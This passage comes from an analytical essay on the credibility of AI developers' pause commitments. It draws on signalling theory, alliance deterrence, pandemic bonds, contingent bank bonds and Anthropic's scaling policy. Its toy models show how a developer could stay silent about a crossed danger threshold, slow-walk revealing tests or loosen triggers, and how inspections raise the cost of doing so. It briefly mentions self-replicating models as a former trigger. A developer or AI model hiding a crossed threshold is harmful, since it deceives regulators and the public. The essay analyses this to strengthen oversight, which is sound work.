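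The opposite effects of different promises are useful evidence about wording, because a general tendency for friendly or powerful states to sign treaties would not explain them. In *Defense Pacts*, Johnson and Leeds (2011) extended the period to 2001 and again found that members of defensive alliances were less likely to be targets. They also checked whether having a strong protector leads a state to pick more fights, much as a financial rescue can lead to careless borrowing, and found no sign of this among members of defensive alliances.

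Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) reached a different conclusion in *Do Alliances Really Deter?*. They objected that comparing states with and without allies doesn't show what happens when a state gains an ally, so they compared the same states before and after an alliance formed. For the years up to 1945, they found no deterrent effect and some evidence that new alliances led to more conflict. A rival may see the alliance as a threat and respond by arming or finding allies of its own.

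Both comparisons may be biased. A before-and-after comparison could make alliances look worse than they are, because states often look for allies when they expect trouble, so disputes could follow an alliance without the alliance causing them. Comparing different states could make alliances look better than they are if governments prefer to promise protection to states that are unlikely to need it. The studies make it plausible that a promise to defend someone can deter an attack, but they do not show that it usually does. Historians also have no daily price from which to infer a would-be attacker's expectations, as Haddad and colleagues had for bond traders.

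### Strong threats are rarely tested

Studying only crises, when someone has challenged a promise and its maker has had to respond, creates a worse problem than including the quiet years. In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal (1989) criticized historians of deterrence for doing this. A crisis usually begins because someone was not deterred. If the most effective threats prevent crises altogether, a collection of crises leaves out the best examples of success and makes deterrence look like a failure.

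Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, showed that the problem can even make a strong commitment appear to weaken deterrence. Earlier studies of crises had found that deterrence seemed no more likely to succeed, and sometimes less likely, when the threatened state had a formal ally. Fearon's explanation is that potential attackers know about the alliance before they start a crisis. The alliance deters most of them, and the few who go ahead are unusually determined or already doubt that the ally will fight, so a further warning is unlikely to stop them.

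In a hypothetical example, 100 potential attackers face a state with a strong ally and another 100 face a state with a weak one.

| | Strong ally | Weak ally |
|---|---|---|
| Potential attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Start a crisis | 10 | 60 |
| Go on to attack | 8 | 30 |
| Share of crises that end in an attack | 80% | 50% |

A strong ally prevented 22 of the 30 attacks that would have taken place with a weak one. Almost all of this effect came before any crisis started, so someone who studied only the 70 crises would miss it and conclude that a strong ally makes an attack more likely.

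Pause clauses could produce the same pattern. Managers who expect their company to follow its clause will tend to have safeguards ready, so the developers that reach the threshold unprepared will mostly be those that never expected to pause. If most of them then break their word, that wouldn't show that pause clauses in general don't work. But a company could abuse this argument to claim credit for any period when its clause isn't triggered. Similarly, many of the 90 potential attackers in the table who didn't attack might never have wanted to.

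The best way around the problem is to find evidence that does not depend on anyone testing the promise. The financial studies measure what people did when they first heard the promise. The lapse in terrorism insurance provides less precise evidence, showing what happened when a promise ended. In each case, people with money at stake had to act on their view of the promise before they knew whether it would be needed.

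### What the promises that worked had in common

For the promises with the best evidence behind them, the promisor could do what it had promised and had a strong reason to. Other people could see roughly when it would have to act, and some watched closely because they had something to lose. The table compares the cases on each point, including alliances, for which the evidence is disputed.

| Promise | Means to act | Interest in acting | Visible trigger | Attentive audience |
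|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's bond purchases | Can create dollars | Wants credit markets to work | Market prices, plus its own judgment | Bond traders |
| ECB's bond purchases | Can create euros | Needs the euro to survive | Interest rates, then a request from a government | Bond traders |
| Terrorism backstop | Federal budget | Bound by law to pay | Treasury certifies the attack | Insurers and lenders |
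| Poison pill | Board can act in a day | Directors want to keep control | Bidder's share of the company | Bidders |
| Defensive alliance | Armed forces | Varies with the ally | An attack | Potential attackers |
| Pause clause | Can stop a training run | Often weak | Mostly the company's own tests | Staff, perhaps rivals and regulators |

A pause clause is strongest on means, since stopping work is easier than buying bonds on a vast scale or getting an army to the battlefield. Its most serious weakness is that the developer has less interest in following through. Investors could believe Draghi before he had published any terms because the ECB had a strong interest in keeping its own currency from breaking up. Readers of a pause clause have less reason to assume that missing details will be filled in favorably, which suggests that precise wording matters more for AI developers than it did for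 the ECB. The terrorism backstop suggests that a legal obligation can also make up for weak interest. The government would not particularly want to pay insurers billions of dollars after an attack, but it has passed a law that obliges it to.

Most pause clauses also lack a trigger that outsiders can see. Anyone can look up a bond price, and a bidder has to disclose a large stake, but outsiders learn whether a model can plan a cyberattack mainly from tests that its developer runs. The terrorism backstop has a milder version of this weakness, because an official decides whether an attack counts. The House bill would require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it has begun considering an event, and would let it announce that it is not considering one. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to announce that it is investigating whether a model has crossed a threshold.

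These features don't guarantee that a promise will work. The list has its own selection problem, because it comes mostly from promises that people remember because they succeeded. In 2008, US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for the power to rescue the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and compared it to a bazooka that you may never need to take out if people know you have it. He had the means and the interest to follow through, and bond traders around the world were watching, but he still had to use the power within two months.

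The audience for a pause clause is harder to judge than Paulson's. A developer's engineers may pay attention because the clause could stop their project, and a rival may care because a pause could give it time. But hardly anyone has to price the chance of a pause. If the developer's shares traded publicly, investors would have to, and a researcher could check whether the share price fell on the day the developer adopted or strengthened its clause. A fall would suggest that investors took the promise seriously. It wouldn't prove this, because the announcement might also make investors suspect that the company knew trouble was coming, as can happen when a board adopts a poison pill.

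## What does making the promise reveal about the promisor?

A developer knows much better than outsiders whether it would stop a valuable project. A sincere developer, as the term is used here, intends to pause when the trigger occurs, even if pausing would seriously harm its own interests. Regulators, job applicants and rivals can't see its intentions, so they judge from what it does, including whether it publishes a pause clause. How much they can learn from the clause depends mainly on how readily an insincere developer would have published the same clause.

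### Why a degree can be informative

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied a similar problem facing employers, who can't tell able applicants from less able ones. Say an able worker produces 2 units and a less able worker 1. Education adds nothing to what either produces, but a year of it takes the less able worker 1 unit of effort and the able worker half a unit. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else.

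Studying raises an able worker's wages by 1 and takes 0.75 of effort, so she studies. A less able worker would need 1.5 of effort for the same raise, so he doesn't. Employers then find that educated workers do produce more, and they keep paying them more. Education is informative because it takes less effort for able workers. If it took 0.75 for both kinds of worker, everyone would study and employers would learn nothing from it.

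Economists call such an act a costly signal. They have applied the idea widely, for example to companies that pay dividends to show investors they are profitable (Nobel Prize's *A. Michael Spence*). *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate.

### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice to send and commits the sender to nothing. It can still be informative. A driver who indicates a left turn, for example, has good reason to be truthful, because nobody wants a crash. Spence (2001) observes in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* that signals aren't very complicated when both sides want accurate information to get through.

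Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when two sides only partly agree on what they want, the one with private information can't credibly report exactly what it knows. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, and the developer wants them 10 points looser. The regulator wouldn't trust an exact number from the developer, because it would expect the developer to understate the danger.

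But the developer can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 70. The regulator responds with restrictions of 85 or 35, the middle of each range. A developer whose model is at exactly 70 would like restrictions of 60, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't mind which report it makes. Developers with more dangerous or safer models do better by telling the truth. If the developer wants restrictions 25 or more points looser than the regulator does, the regulator learns nothing from its reports.

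A company's statement that it takes safety seriously reveals little, because a company that doesn't could say the same and lose almost nothing. A pause clause should reveal more, since the company has something to lose by breaking it.

### Paying now or paying later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished sinking costs from tying hands. A leader who mobilizes troops sinks costs, because the money is gone whether or not a war follows. A leader who publicly threatens war ties their own hands. The threat costs nothing when it is made, but voters may punish the leader for backing down later. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost.

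A pause clause mostly limits what the promisor can do later. Writing one takes some staff time, but the promisor gives up nothing else unless the trigger occurs.

In the earlier example, a clause brought goodwill worth 150 and carried a 10 percent chance of a pause costing 400, so its expected cost was 40. An insincere developer would expect to lose at most that much, because if the trigger occurs it will either pause or break its promise, whichever is cheaper. It will therefore publish the clause for the goodwill. It would be put off only if it thought the chance of the trigger was above 37.5 percent and breaking the promise would hurt it about as much as pausing.

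The right to revise the text makes this worse. If the developer could rewrite the clause and lose 100 from the embarrassment, it would benefit from publishing even if it were certain that the trigger would occur.

A sincere developer means to pause anyway, so the clause adds little burden beyond the occasional false alarm. It therefore burdens insincere developers more, as Spence's theory requires. But this difference deters them from publishing the clause only if they expect to face the trigger and can't easily get out of the promise. The same clause is therefore better evidence of sincerity from a developer that expected to reach the threshold within a year than from one that expected to take ten.

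### From 50 percent to 56

Suppose a reader initially thinks a developer is as likely to be sincere as not. Of 100 such developers, 50 would be sincere. In the table, 90 percent of the sincere developers publish a pause clause. The clause is "easy" if 70 percent of insincere developers would also publish it, and "demanding" if only 20 percent would.

| | Sincere | Insincere | Share who are sincere |
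|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an easy clause | 45 | 35 | 56% |
| Don't publish it | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Publish a demanding clause | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Don't publish it | 5 | 40 | 11% |

Publishing an easy clause raises the reader's confidence that a developer is sincere only from 50 to 56 percent, because most insincere developers publish it too. Failing to publish one is more informative, since it lowers confidence to 25 percent. An easy clause would therefore give the reader more reason to think worse of developer B than to think well of developer A.

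These percentages are the probability that the developer is sincere, not the honour probability. If a sincere developer has an 80 percent chance of pausing and an insincere one 10 percent, the reader should put the chance of a pause at 45 percent before seeing any clause, 49 percent after seeing an easy one and 67 percent after seeing a demanding one. This increase doesn't belong in the formula for the value of the promise, because the promise hasn't made the developer any more likely to pause.

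A clause can become better evidence of sincerity if the developer keeps it as test results approach the threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that 36 of the 45 sincere developers keep their easy clause at that point, while only 7 of the 35 insincere ones do. A reader should then be 84 percent confident that a developer that kept its clause is sincere, compared with 24 percent for one that dropped it. A developer can have honest reasons for dropping a clause, such as discovering that its tests don't measure the danger, so a withdrawal like Anthropic's is not proof of bad faith.

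### Do people punish a broken promise?

Tying hands works only if somebody punishes the promisor for backing down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for this punishment with survey experiments. Americans read versions of a story in which one country invaded its neighbor. Approval was 16 points lower for a president who threatened to send troops and then didn't than for one who stayed out from the start. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

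A developer that promises to hold back is more like a president who promises to stay out of a war than one who threatens to fight. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested how 2,226 Americans reacted when a president broke either commitment. When the US stayed out of the war, 51 percent approved of a president who had said it would, against 29 percent for one who had threatened to fight. When the US fought, 53 percent approved of a president who had threatened to, against 41 percent for one who had promised to stay out. Breaking the promise of restraint therefore lowered approval by 12 points, compared with 22 for the empty threat. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2021, they found a penalty for the empty threat but none for the broken promise of restraint.

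Even in the original experiment, the 12-point penalty almost disappeared when respondents read that the president had received new information and that military experts supported the change. This is a problem for pause clauses because an AI developer constantly learns new things about its models and can usually find an expert who agrees with it. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether its explanation for not pausing was sound or just convenient.

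There are other reasons to expect the penalty for AI companies to be smaller than Tomz's figure. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that some of the disapproval of leaders who back down is for threatening war in the first place. Hardly anyone would disapprove of a company for having promised to be careful. In Chaudoin's experiment in *Promises or policies?* (2014), only people with no opinion on trade cared when they learned that their leader had broken a trade agreement, and people who already favored or opposed free trade barely reacted. A post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), argues that leaders lose support mainly when backing down makes them look incompetent. Investors might think a developer more competent for dropping a clause that was about to make it lose the lead.

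Survey respondents also read about imaginary presidents whose threats are perfectly clear. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) studied real crises since 1945 and found hardly any audience costs. Leaders rarely made threats that left them no way out. The Eisenhower administration, for instance, promised to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing." Leaders who did back down could say that the other side's action wasn't the kind they had warned about.

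If leaders avoid making threats they may have to abandon, large audience costs would seldom appear in the historical record even if they were real. Opponents do seem to expect these costs. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatened a US military base. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 29 points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The share who thought an attack was likely also rose by more than 20 points when the leader made a threat, whether that leader was elected or a dictator.

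Together, the studies suggest that audiences impose a modest penalty for breaking a clear promise they are watching. But a typical pause clause is vague, and most of the public has never heard of it. The people most likely to punish a breach are the developer's safety staff and the officials who deal with the company, and none of these experiments included them.

### Conditional pledges on climate change

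These experiments concern what happens after someone breaks a promise, while *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) studies how people respond when they first hear one. More than 120 countries have made climate pledges that depend partly on foreign money or on what other countries do. In October 2021, just before a major climate summit, the researchers surveyed over 10,000 people in ten countries, including China, India and the United States.

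The researchers first asked each person how far their own country should promise to cut emissions by 2030. They later described an imaginary pledge by another country, based on that answer. If the person had answered 40 percent, the other country might pledge 30, 40 or 50 percent whatever others did, or it might pledge 30 or 40 percent and offer another 10 if others agreed to the same. The researchers then asked again what the person's own country should promise.

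Only the unconditional 50 percent pledge made people more ambitious, and only slightly. A pledge of 40 percent with another 10 on offer did not, although it could have led to the same total. A pledge of 30 percent with another 10 on offer made people less ambitious than a plain 40 percent did. It made no consistent difference whether respondents saw the other country as similar to their own. (The combined results leave out Germany, where a coding error had spoiled the survey.)

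In another experiment, respondents chose which of two poorer countries should get help with cutting emissions. They generally favored countries whose pledges were unconditional, unless the conditional part came on top of a large unconditional one. But people liked conditions on their own country's most ambitious pledges, where making the last 10 points conditional raised support by about 5 percentage points. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges appeal mainly to audiences at home.

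The closest AI equivalent is a competitor-contingent commitment, since these pledges depended on what other countries did rather than on the discovery of a danger. The results give reason to doubt that "we will pause if others do" would by itself create much public pressure on rival companies. Aklin and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that respondents thought the conditional pledgers were insincere, but they did not test this separately. They also point out that officials and interest groups may pay closer attention than the public does. A rival's board would have good reason to read the conditions carefully when deciding whether to pause.

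### Making the promise harder to copy

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two kinds of signal to Fearon's pair. Installment costs fall due over time, and the sender can't recover them. The sender incurs reducible costs at the start but can earn some of them back. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four kinds to AI. The last column of the table extends them to pause clauses.

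| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example | For a pause clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only on backing down | Public commitment to test models | Publishing the clause |
| Sunk | At the start | Large investment in testing facilities | Building safeguards early |
| Installment | Over time | Continuing verification of AI systems | Paying for outside inspections every year |
| Reducible | At the start, partly recoverable | More interpretable models | A deposit, returned for compliance |

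When the trigger is unlikely, spending money in advance is much better evidence of sincerity than a promise alone, because the developer pays whether or not the trigger occurs. Suppose a developer must build safeguards that cost 200 to earn goodwill worth 150. An insincere developer would lose 50, so it has no reason to build them, while a sincere one that values the extra public safety at 100 would gain 50. The spending has to be on something an insincere company wouldn't want anyway. Security that stops rivals from stealing a model is a poor signal, however expensive, because any company would want it.

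Outside verification makes it harder for a developer to avoid the trigger by not looking for it. An insincere developer that runs its own tests may expect a 10 percent chance of having to admit that it crossed the threshold, even if the chance of crossing it is 40 percent. With independent inspectors on site, it has to plan for a chance closer to 40 percent. In the earlier example, that would be just enough to deter it from publishing the clause.

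A penalty for breaking the promise, such as a forfeited bond, may be an excellent way to make developers pause but a poor way to find out which of them are sincere. Once breaking the promise costs more than pausing, even an insincere developer would pause, so readers learn nothing more about its sincerity from a larger penalty. And if the trigger is very unlikely, even a severe penalty won't stop insincere developers from publishing the promise.

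Costly signals don't always persuade people. Quek tested the four mechanisms and found that each could make a message more credible when the cost was high, and that reducible costs could do so even when the cost was low. But Takei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Quek in which people who were determined to act spent more to show it, and the recipients took no notice. CSET also warns that companies and governments may see the same costs differently.

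One of the report's own examples shows the difficulty. Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar, and CSET treated the delay as a costly signal of restraint. Anthropic really did give up something, which makes the delay better evidence than a promise to delay would have been. But outsiders at the time could have taken it for a product that wasn't ready. (Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, sat on the board of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI when it came out.)

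### Is a signal a benefit?

Signalling can be pure waste. In the example of the two kinds of worker, suppose half are able. If nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average output, 1.5. With signalling, the less able earn 1, while the able earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them with 1.25. Both are worse off, and the economy produces the same amount as before. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present this as the main lesson of the model.

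The result changes if employers can use the information to match people with jobs that suit them, as in a version of the model examined in *Reconsidering Spence* (Perri, 2014). Education still teaches nothing useful, but the economy can produce more because of the better matches. Similarly, if a pause clause helps a safety researcher choose an employer that will listen to her, she may do more good there. If the clause only moves goodwill from developer B to developer A, it benefits A but not the public.

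A regulator's decision shows how to measure the benefit. Suppose inspecting a developer costs 20 and prevents harm of 50 if the developer is insincere, but achieves nothing if it is sincere. With no other information about the 100 developers, the regulator should inspect them all, at a cost of 2,000, because inspecting none would allow the 50 insincere ones to cause harm of 2,500.

A well-informed regulator can skip inspecting the 55 developers that published the demanding clause. This saves 1,100 in inspections, but the 10 insincere developers among them cause harm of 500, so the clause is worth 600 to the public. Skipping the 80 developers that published the easy clause would save 1,600 but allow harm of 1,750, so the regulator still inspects everyone and the easy clause is worth nothing.

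A regulator that mistook the easy clause for the demanding one would skip those 80 inspections and leave the public 150 worse off than if nobody had published anything. Rewarding a demanding clause with fewer inspections can lead to the same mistake. The reward gives insincere developers more reason to publish the clause, and the share who do may rise from 20 percent toward 70 while regulators still rely on the old figure.

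## Why might the condition never have arisen?

An uneventful record can mislead a regulator as badly as an easy clause can. Suppose a developer has had a pause clause for three years and has never paused. This could have at least six explanations, and the clause deserves different credit under each. In the table, a dangerous model is one that could do the kind of harm the clause covers.

| What happened | Credit for the clause | Evidence that would point to it |
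|---|---|---|
| No dangerous model arrived | For standing ready | Outside tests find no dangerous ability |
| The clause led the developer to build safeguards in time | For the protection they gave | Safety spending rises after the clause appears, and internal plans cite it |
| The developer would have built them in time anyway | For standing ready in case they were late | Similar developers without a clause built them too |
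| The trigger occurred, but the developer missed it or didn't declare it | None, and blame if this was deliberate | Outside testers get a different result |
| A dangerous model arrived, but the trigger was too narrow to catch it | Little | The published threshold lies well beyond the danger |
| The developer weakened the clause first | For standing ready until then | The old and new versions differ |

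The following example, with invented numbers, uses Bayes' rule to revise the odds as evidence comes in. A reader first divides 100 developers with this record as shown in the next table. An outside group then tests each developer's models. If a dangerous model did arrive, the group has an 80 percent chance of reporting one. If none did, it has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm.

| Explanation | Cases at first | Cases with a report of danger | Share of those reports |
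|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous model | 40 | 2 | 4% |
| Clause led to safeguards | 10 | 8 | 16% |
| Safeguards anyway | 15 | 12 | 24% |
| Trigger missed or undeclared | 15 | 12 | 24% |
| Trigger too narrow | 10 | 8 | 16% |
| Clause weakened first | 10 | 8 | 16% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100% |

If the testers report danger, it is very unlikely that the developer was simply lucky. The chance that the clause worked rises from 10 to 16 percent, and the chance that the developer missed or hid the trigger rises in the same proportion, from 15 to 24 percent, so the report alone is no reason to think better or worse of the developer. If the testers find nothing, the chance that no dangerous model arrived rises from 40 to 76 percent.

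Some of the remaining explanations are easy to check. Anyone can compare published versions of a clause and see whether its threshold covers what the testers found. If the clause passes both checks, 16 of the 50 cases are ruled out. If the testers also find that strong safeguards were in place before the dangerous model arrived, the 12 cases of a missed or undeclared trigger are ruled out too. That leaves 2 false alarms, 8 cases in which the clause led to the safeguards, and 12 in which the safeguards would have come anyway. Outsiders can rarely tell the last two groups apart, because they rarely know when and why the company started work on the safeguards.

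### An epidemic that didn't count

Faulty triggers are easiest to study when the terms and the facts are public, as they were for the World Bank's pandemic bonds. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, the bank set up a fund to get money quickly to poor countries facing an epidemic. In July 2017 it arranged up to $425 million of coverage by selling bonds to investors and making similar contracts with insurers. If a qualifying outbreak occurred within three years, the investors and insurers would lose some or all of the money they had put at risk. Otherwise the bondholders would get their money back, and they collected interest in the meantime.

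Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. By the time the outbreak ended in June 2020, the World Health Organization had recorded 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths. Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *The devil's in the detail* why the bonds paid nothing. The bonds would have paid $45 million after 250 confirmed deaths, but only if at least 20 people had also died in a second country. In 2019, while Ebola was still spreading in Congo, the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported only three confirmed infections in a neighboring country.

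When asked why the bonds had not paid out, the World Bank's Michael Bennett said they covered cross-border events, as Strohecker reported for Reuters. He described the contract accurately, but the fund was meant to stop outbreaks before they became pandemics, and waiting for 20 deaths abroad worked against that. Delay is also expensive. In 2014, WHO put the cost of an effective response to Ebola at $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

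The main fault was in the terms, but the Center for Global Development also notes that some countries struggle to record deaths. The outbreak in Uganda may therefore have killed more people, and come closer to the trigger, than the records show.

The terms were strict partly because the fund had to attract investors to its bonds. Tacheva and colleagues cite Global Health Advocates, a campaign group, which argued that this required making payouts unlikely. The group put the cost of the cover at $39 million a year and the expected payout at $20 million. *Consider inequality*, an article about the coronavirus epidemic, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions. A developer choosing its own threshold has a similar incentive, because its board is more likely to approve a clause that nobody expects to use.

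The bonds did eventually pay. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the fund allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries for Covid-19 in April 2020. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums. The bank points out that the world's poorest countries had only 0.62 percent of recorded cases when the outbreak met the conditions. However, the terms ruled out any payment in the first 12 weeks, and by April the virus had spread around the world, so the trigger wasn't a good one just because the payout exceeded the premiums.

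Congo did receive $61.4 million for Ebola from a separate pool of cash, which a committee could release without waiting for a formula. Discretion worked better than a fixed rule here, but the committee had little reason to withhold money that donors had already given. A developer deciding whether to stop its own project has much more reason not to act.

### Bank bonds that absorbed losses too late

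A contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, turns into shares or loses its value if the bank that issued it gets into trouble. Regulators encouraged banks to issue CoCos after the 2007–08 financial crisis so that investors would bear losses instead of taxpayers. The usual trigger is a fall in the bank's capital ratio, roughly shareholders' money as a share of the bank's risk-adjusted assets. The trigger is supposed to strengthen a bank while it can still be saved. Choi and Zhang (*Creditors, Shareholders, and Losers In Between*, 2025) count more than $714 billion of these bonds, issued by over 360 banks between 2009 and 2022.

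*CoCos in Europe* (Martino, Nigro and Vos) reports that no CoCo absorbed losses in the first decade while its bank was still a going concern. *ELACs not TLACs* (Allen, Golfari and Won) reports that every conversion followed a regulator's declaration that the bank was no longer viable, when its capital was still far above the trigger. The lack of earlier conversions therefore doesn't show that banks stayed healthy, or that the bonds made them more careful. Spain's Banco Popular, for example, reported a capital ratio of 10 percent in early 2017. Its bonds had triggers of 7 and 5.125 percent, and it failed soon afterward without reaching either.

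GlobalCapital's *Going concern capital from RAC to ruin* reports that when the French bank BPCE issued a bond with a 7 percent trigger, market participants scoffed at the idea that the trigger made it riskier, because they expected the bank to collapse long before its capital fell that far. This suggests that a good way to test whether a trigger is out of reach is to check whether the people who would lose money when the condition is met want anything extra for accepting it. If they don't, they probably don't expect it to matter.

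Choi and Zhang argue that the trigger measured the wrong thing, because a bank's capital can look adequate while a run drains its cash. Triggering the bonds can also make the bank's situation worse by showing depositors that it is weak. Choi and Zhang recommend that regulators act early, and perhaps trigger the bonds at several banks at once so that nobody can tell which one is in trouble. *Regulatory Forbearance, CoCos, and Bank Risk-Shifting* (Chan and van Wijnbergen, 2017) models a regulator for whom conversion has drawbacks, and who converts the bonds only if doing so would raise the bank's capital enough.

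Even afterward, people may disagree about whether a trigger occurred. In March 2023, when UBS took over the failing bank Credit Suisse, the Swiss regulator FINMA wrote off about 16 billion francs of its CoCos. A Swiss court overturned the decision in October 2025, finding that the event named in the contract had not happened, since Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements (JURIST, *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful*, 2025). Martino, Perotti and Vos (2026) reported that FINMA would appeal, and the dispute has since reached the Federal Supreme Court (Lindemann Law, *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*). Capital ratios are published and calculated with an agreed formula, but there is no comparable measure of a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

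### Neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its tests for biological risk had left it in a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But a model can pass those tests without being much help to someone trying to make a weapon, so the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

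Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. The wording of its policy favored this choice because, since October 2024, it had required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so an inconclusive test counted against the model. If the policy had instead required proof that the model was dangerous, Anthropic could have carried on as before with the same test results.

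Anthropic deserves some credit for adopting safeguards without proof that they were needed, but it also describes their cost as reasonable. A developer that would have to stop training has much more reason to read an ambiguous result in its own favor. So uncertain tests are probably a bigger problem for pause clauses than for escalation clauses.

### Keeping quiet as a third option

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, has said he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. By his account, declaring that a model had crossed either of two higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown that he thought would bring the public little benefit. He did not think that Anthropic had made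 any unreasonable judgments.

Karnofsky was defending the removal of the old commitments, so he had reason to emphasize their side effects. Still, a company gains little by admitting that its risk assessors felt such pressure, and other developers' assessors probably feel it too.

The pressure changes the earlier example, in which a developer could build safeguards for 100 or risk a pause that would cost it 400. Suppose the developer can also skip the safeguards and say nothing when the model crosses the threshold. If outsiders find out, it loses 600 through a forced pause and lost trust. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of 60, which is less than the cost of the safeguards. The developer therefore doesn't build them, even if it would certainly have to pause after declaring the trigger.

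A more believable promise can then make things worse. If the developer has only a 10 percent chance of having to pause after a declaration, its expected loss from declaring is 40, so it tells the truth and probably won't have to pause. Above 15 percent, it loses less by staying silent, and the public gets neither a pause nor the truth. Karnofsky similarly argues that honest risk reports are easier to write if they don't automatically lead to severe consequences.

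His solution was to remove the automatic pause. Another option is to make silence riskier. If inspectors raise the chance of discovery to 25 percent, silence costs 150, and the developer will build safeguards whenever the honour probability is above 0.25, as in the original example. The threshold is a one in six chance of discovery, at which silence and safeguards both cost 100.

A developer can also avoid a declaration without lying, by delaying the most revealing tests or making little effort to draw out what the model can do. Ambiguous evidence makes this less risky for the developer, because if outsiders catch it, it can plausibly claim an honest disagreement. If that excuse cut the penalty from 600 to 300, the developer would build safeguards only if inspectors had a better than one in three chance of catching it.

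### Redrawing the line

Companies also move their thresholds, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic's record of changes to its policy has several examples. In October 2024 the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it decided that early forms of this ability did not require them. A model that reached that point would lead only to more tests and faster preparation. The company has also added thresholds, including one in the same update for models that could significantly advance AI development. In May 2025, the month it put its stronger security standard into force, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

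Whether a condition arises can depend heavily on how it is defined, as the threshold for automated AI research shows. Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest extended progress seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling is demanding because if the normal rate were a ninefold improvement in a year, the doubled rate would be about an 81-fold improvement.

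Version 3.4 clarified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made research twice as fast while other sources of progress slowed by half, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This holds even if progress would have been much slower without the tools. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which may be absent in this case.

This makes sense for that purpose, but it means the threshold can stay uncrossed while AI takes over much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. In a survey that March, the median respondent on its research teams estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Neither figure would cross the threshold by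 itself, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

### Waiting for rivals

The definition also affects Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments, because the policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses this threshold. Appendix A of version 3.4 lists three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
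|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
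| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay when several companies have highly capable models and even one of them is careless. If Anthropic had five such rivals, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only a 33 percent chance that all five could. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival.

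Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it does not commit to doing so. Karnofsky thought Appendix A mostly signaled intentions, and that its benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small. If nothing triggers these commitments in a given year, that is therefore weak evidence that AI was safe that year. The race may have been close, or one rival may have kept its safety work secret.

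In the essay *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to June 4, 2026, the Anthropic Institute wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a prediction about the company's own conduct, which is weaker than a promise. The condition also depends on systems for checking compliance that do not yet exist.

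Building ways to verify a pause will be hard. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that the computers involved have many other uses. Each company would need to be sure that the others, including those in other countries, had stopped. Arms control treaties have dealt with similar problems, but the inspections and trust behind them took decades to develop. The essay also leaves open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

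### When the law discourages the trigger

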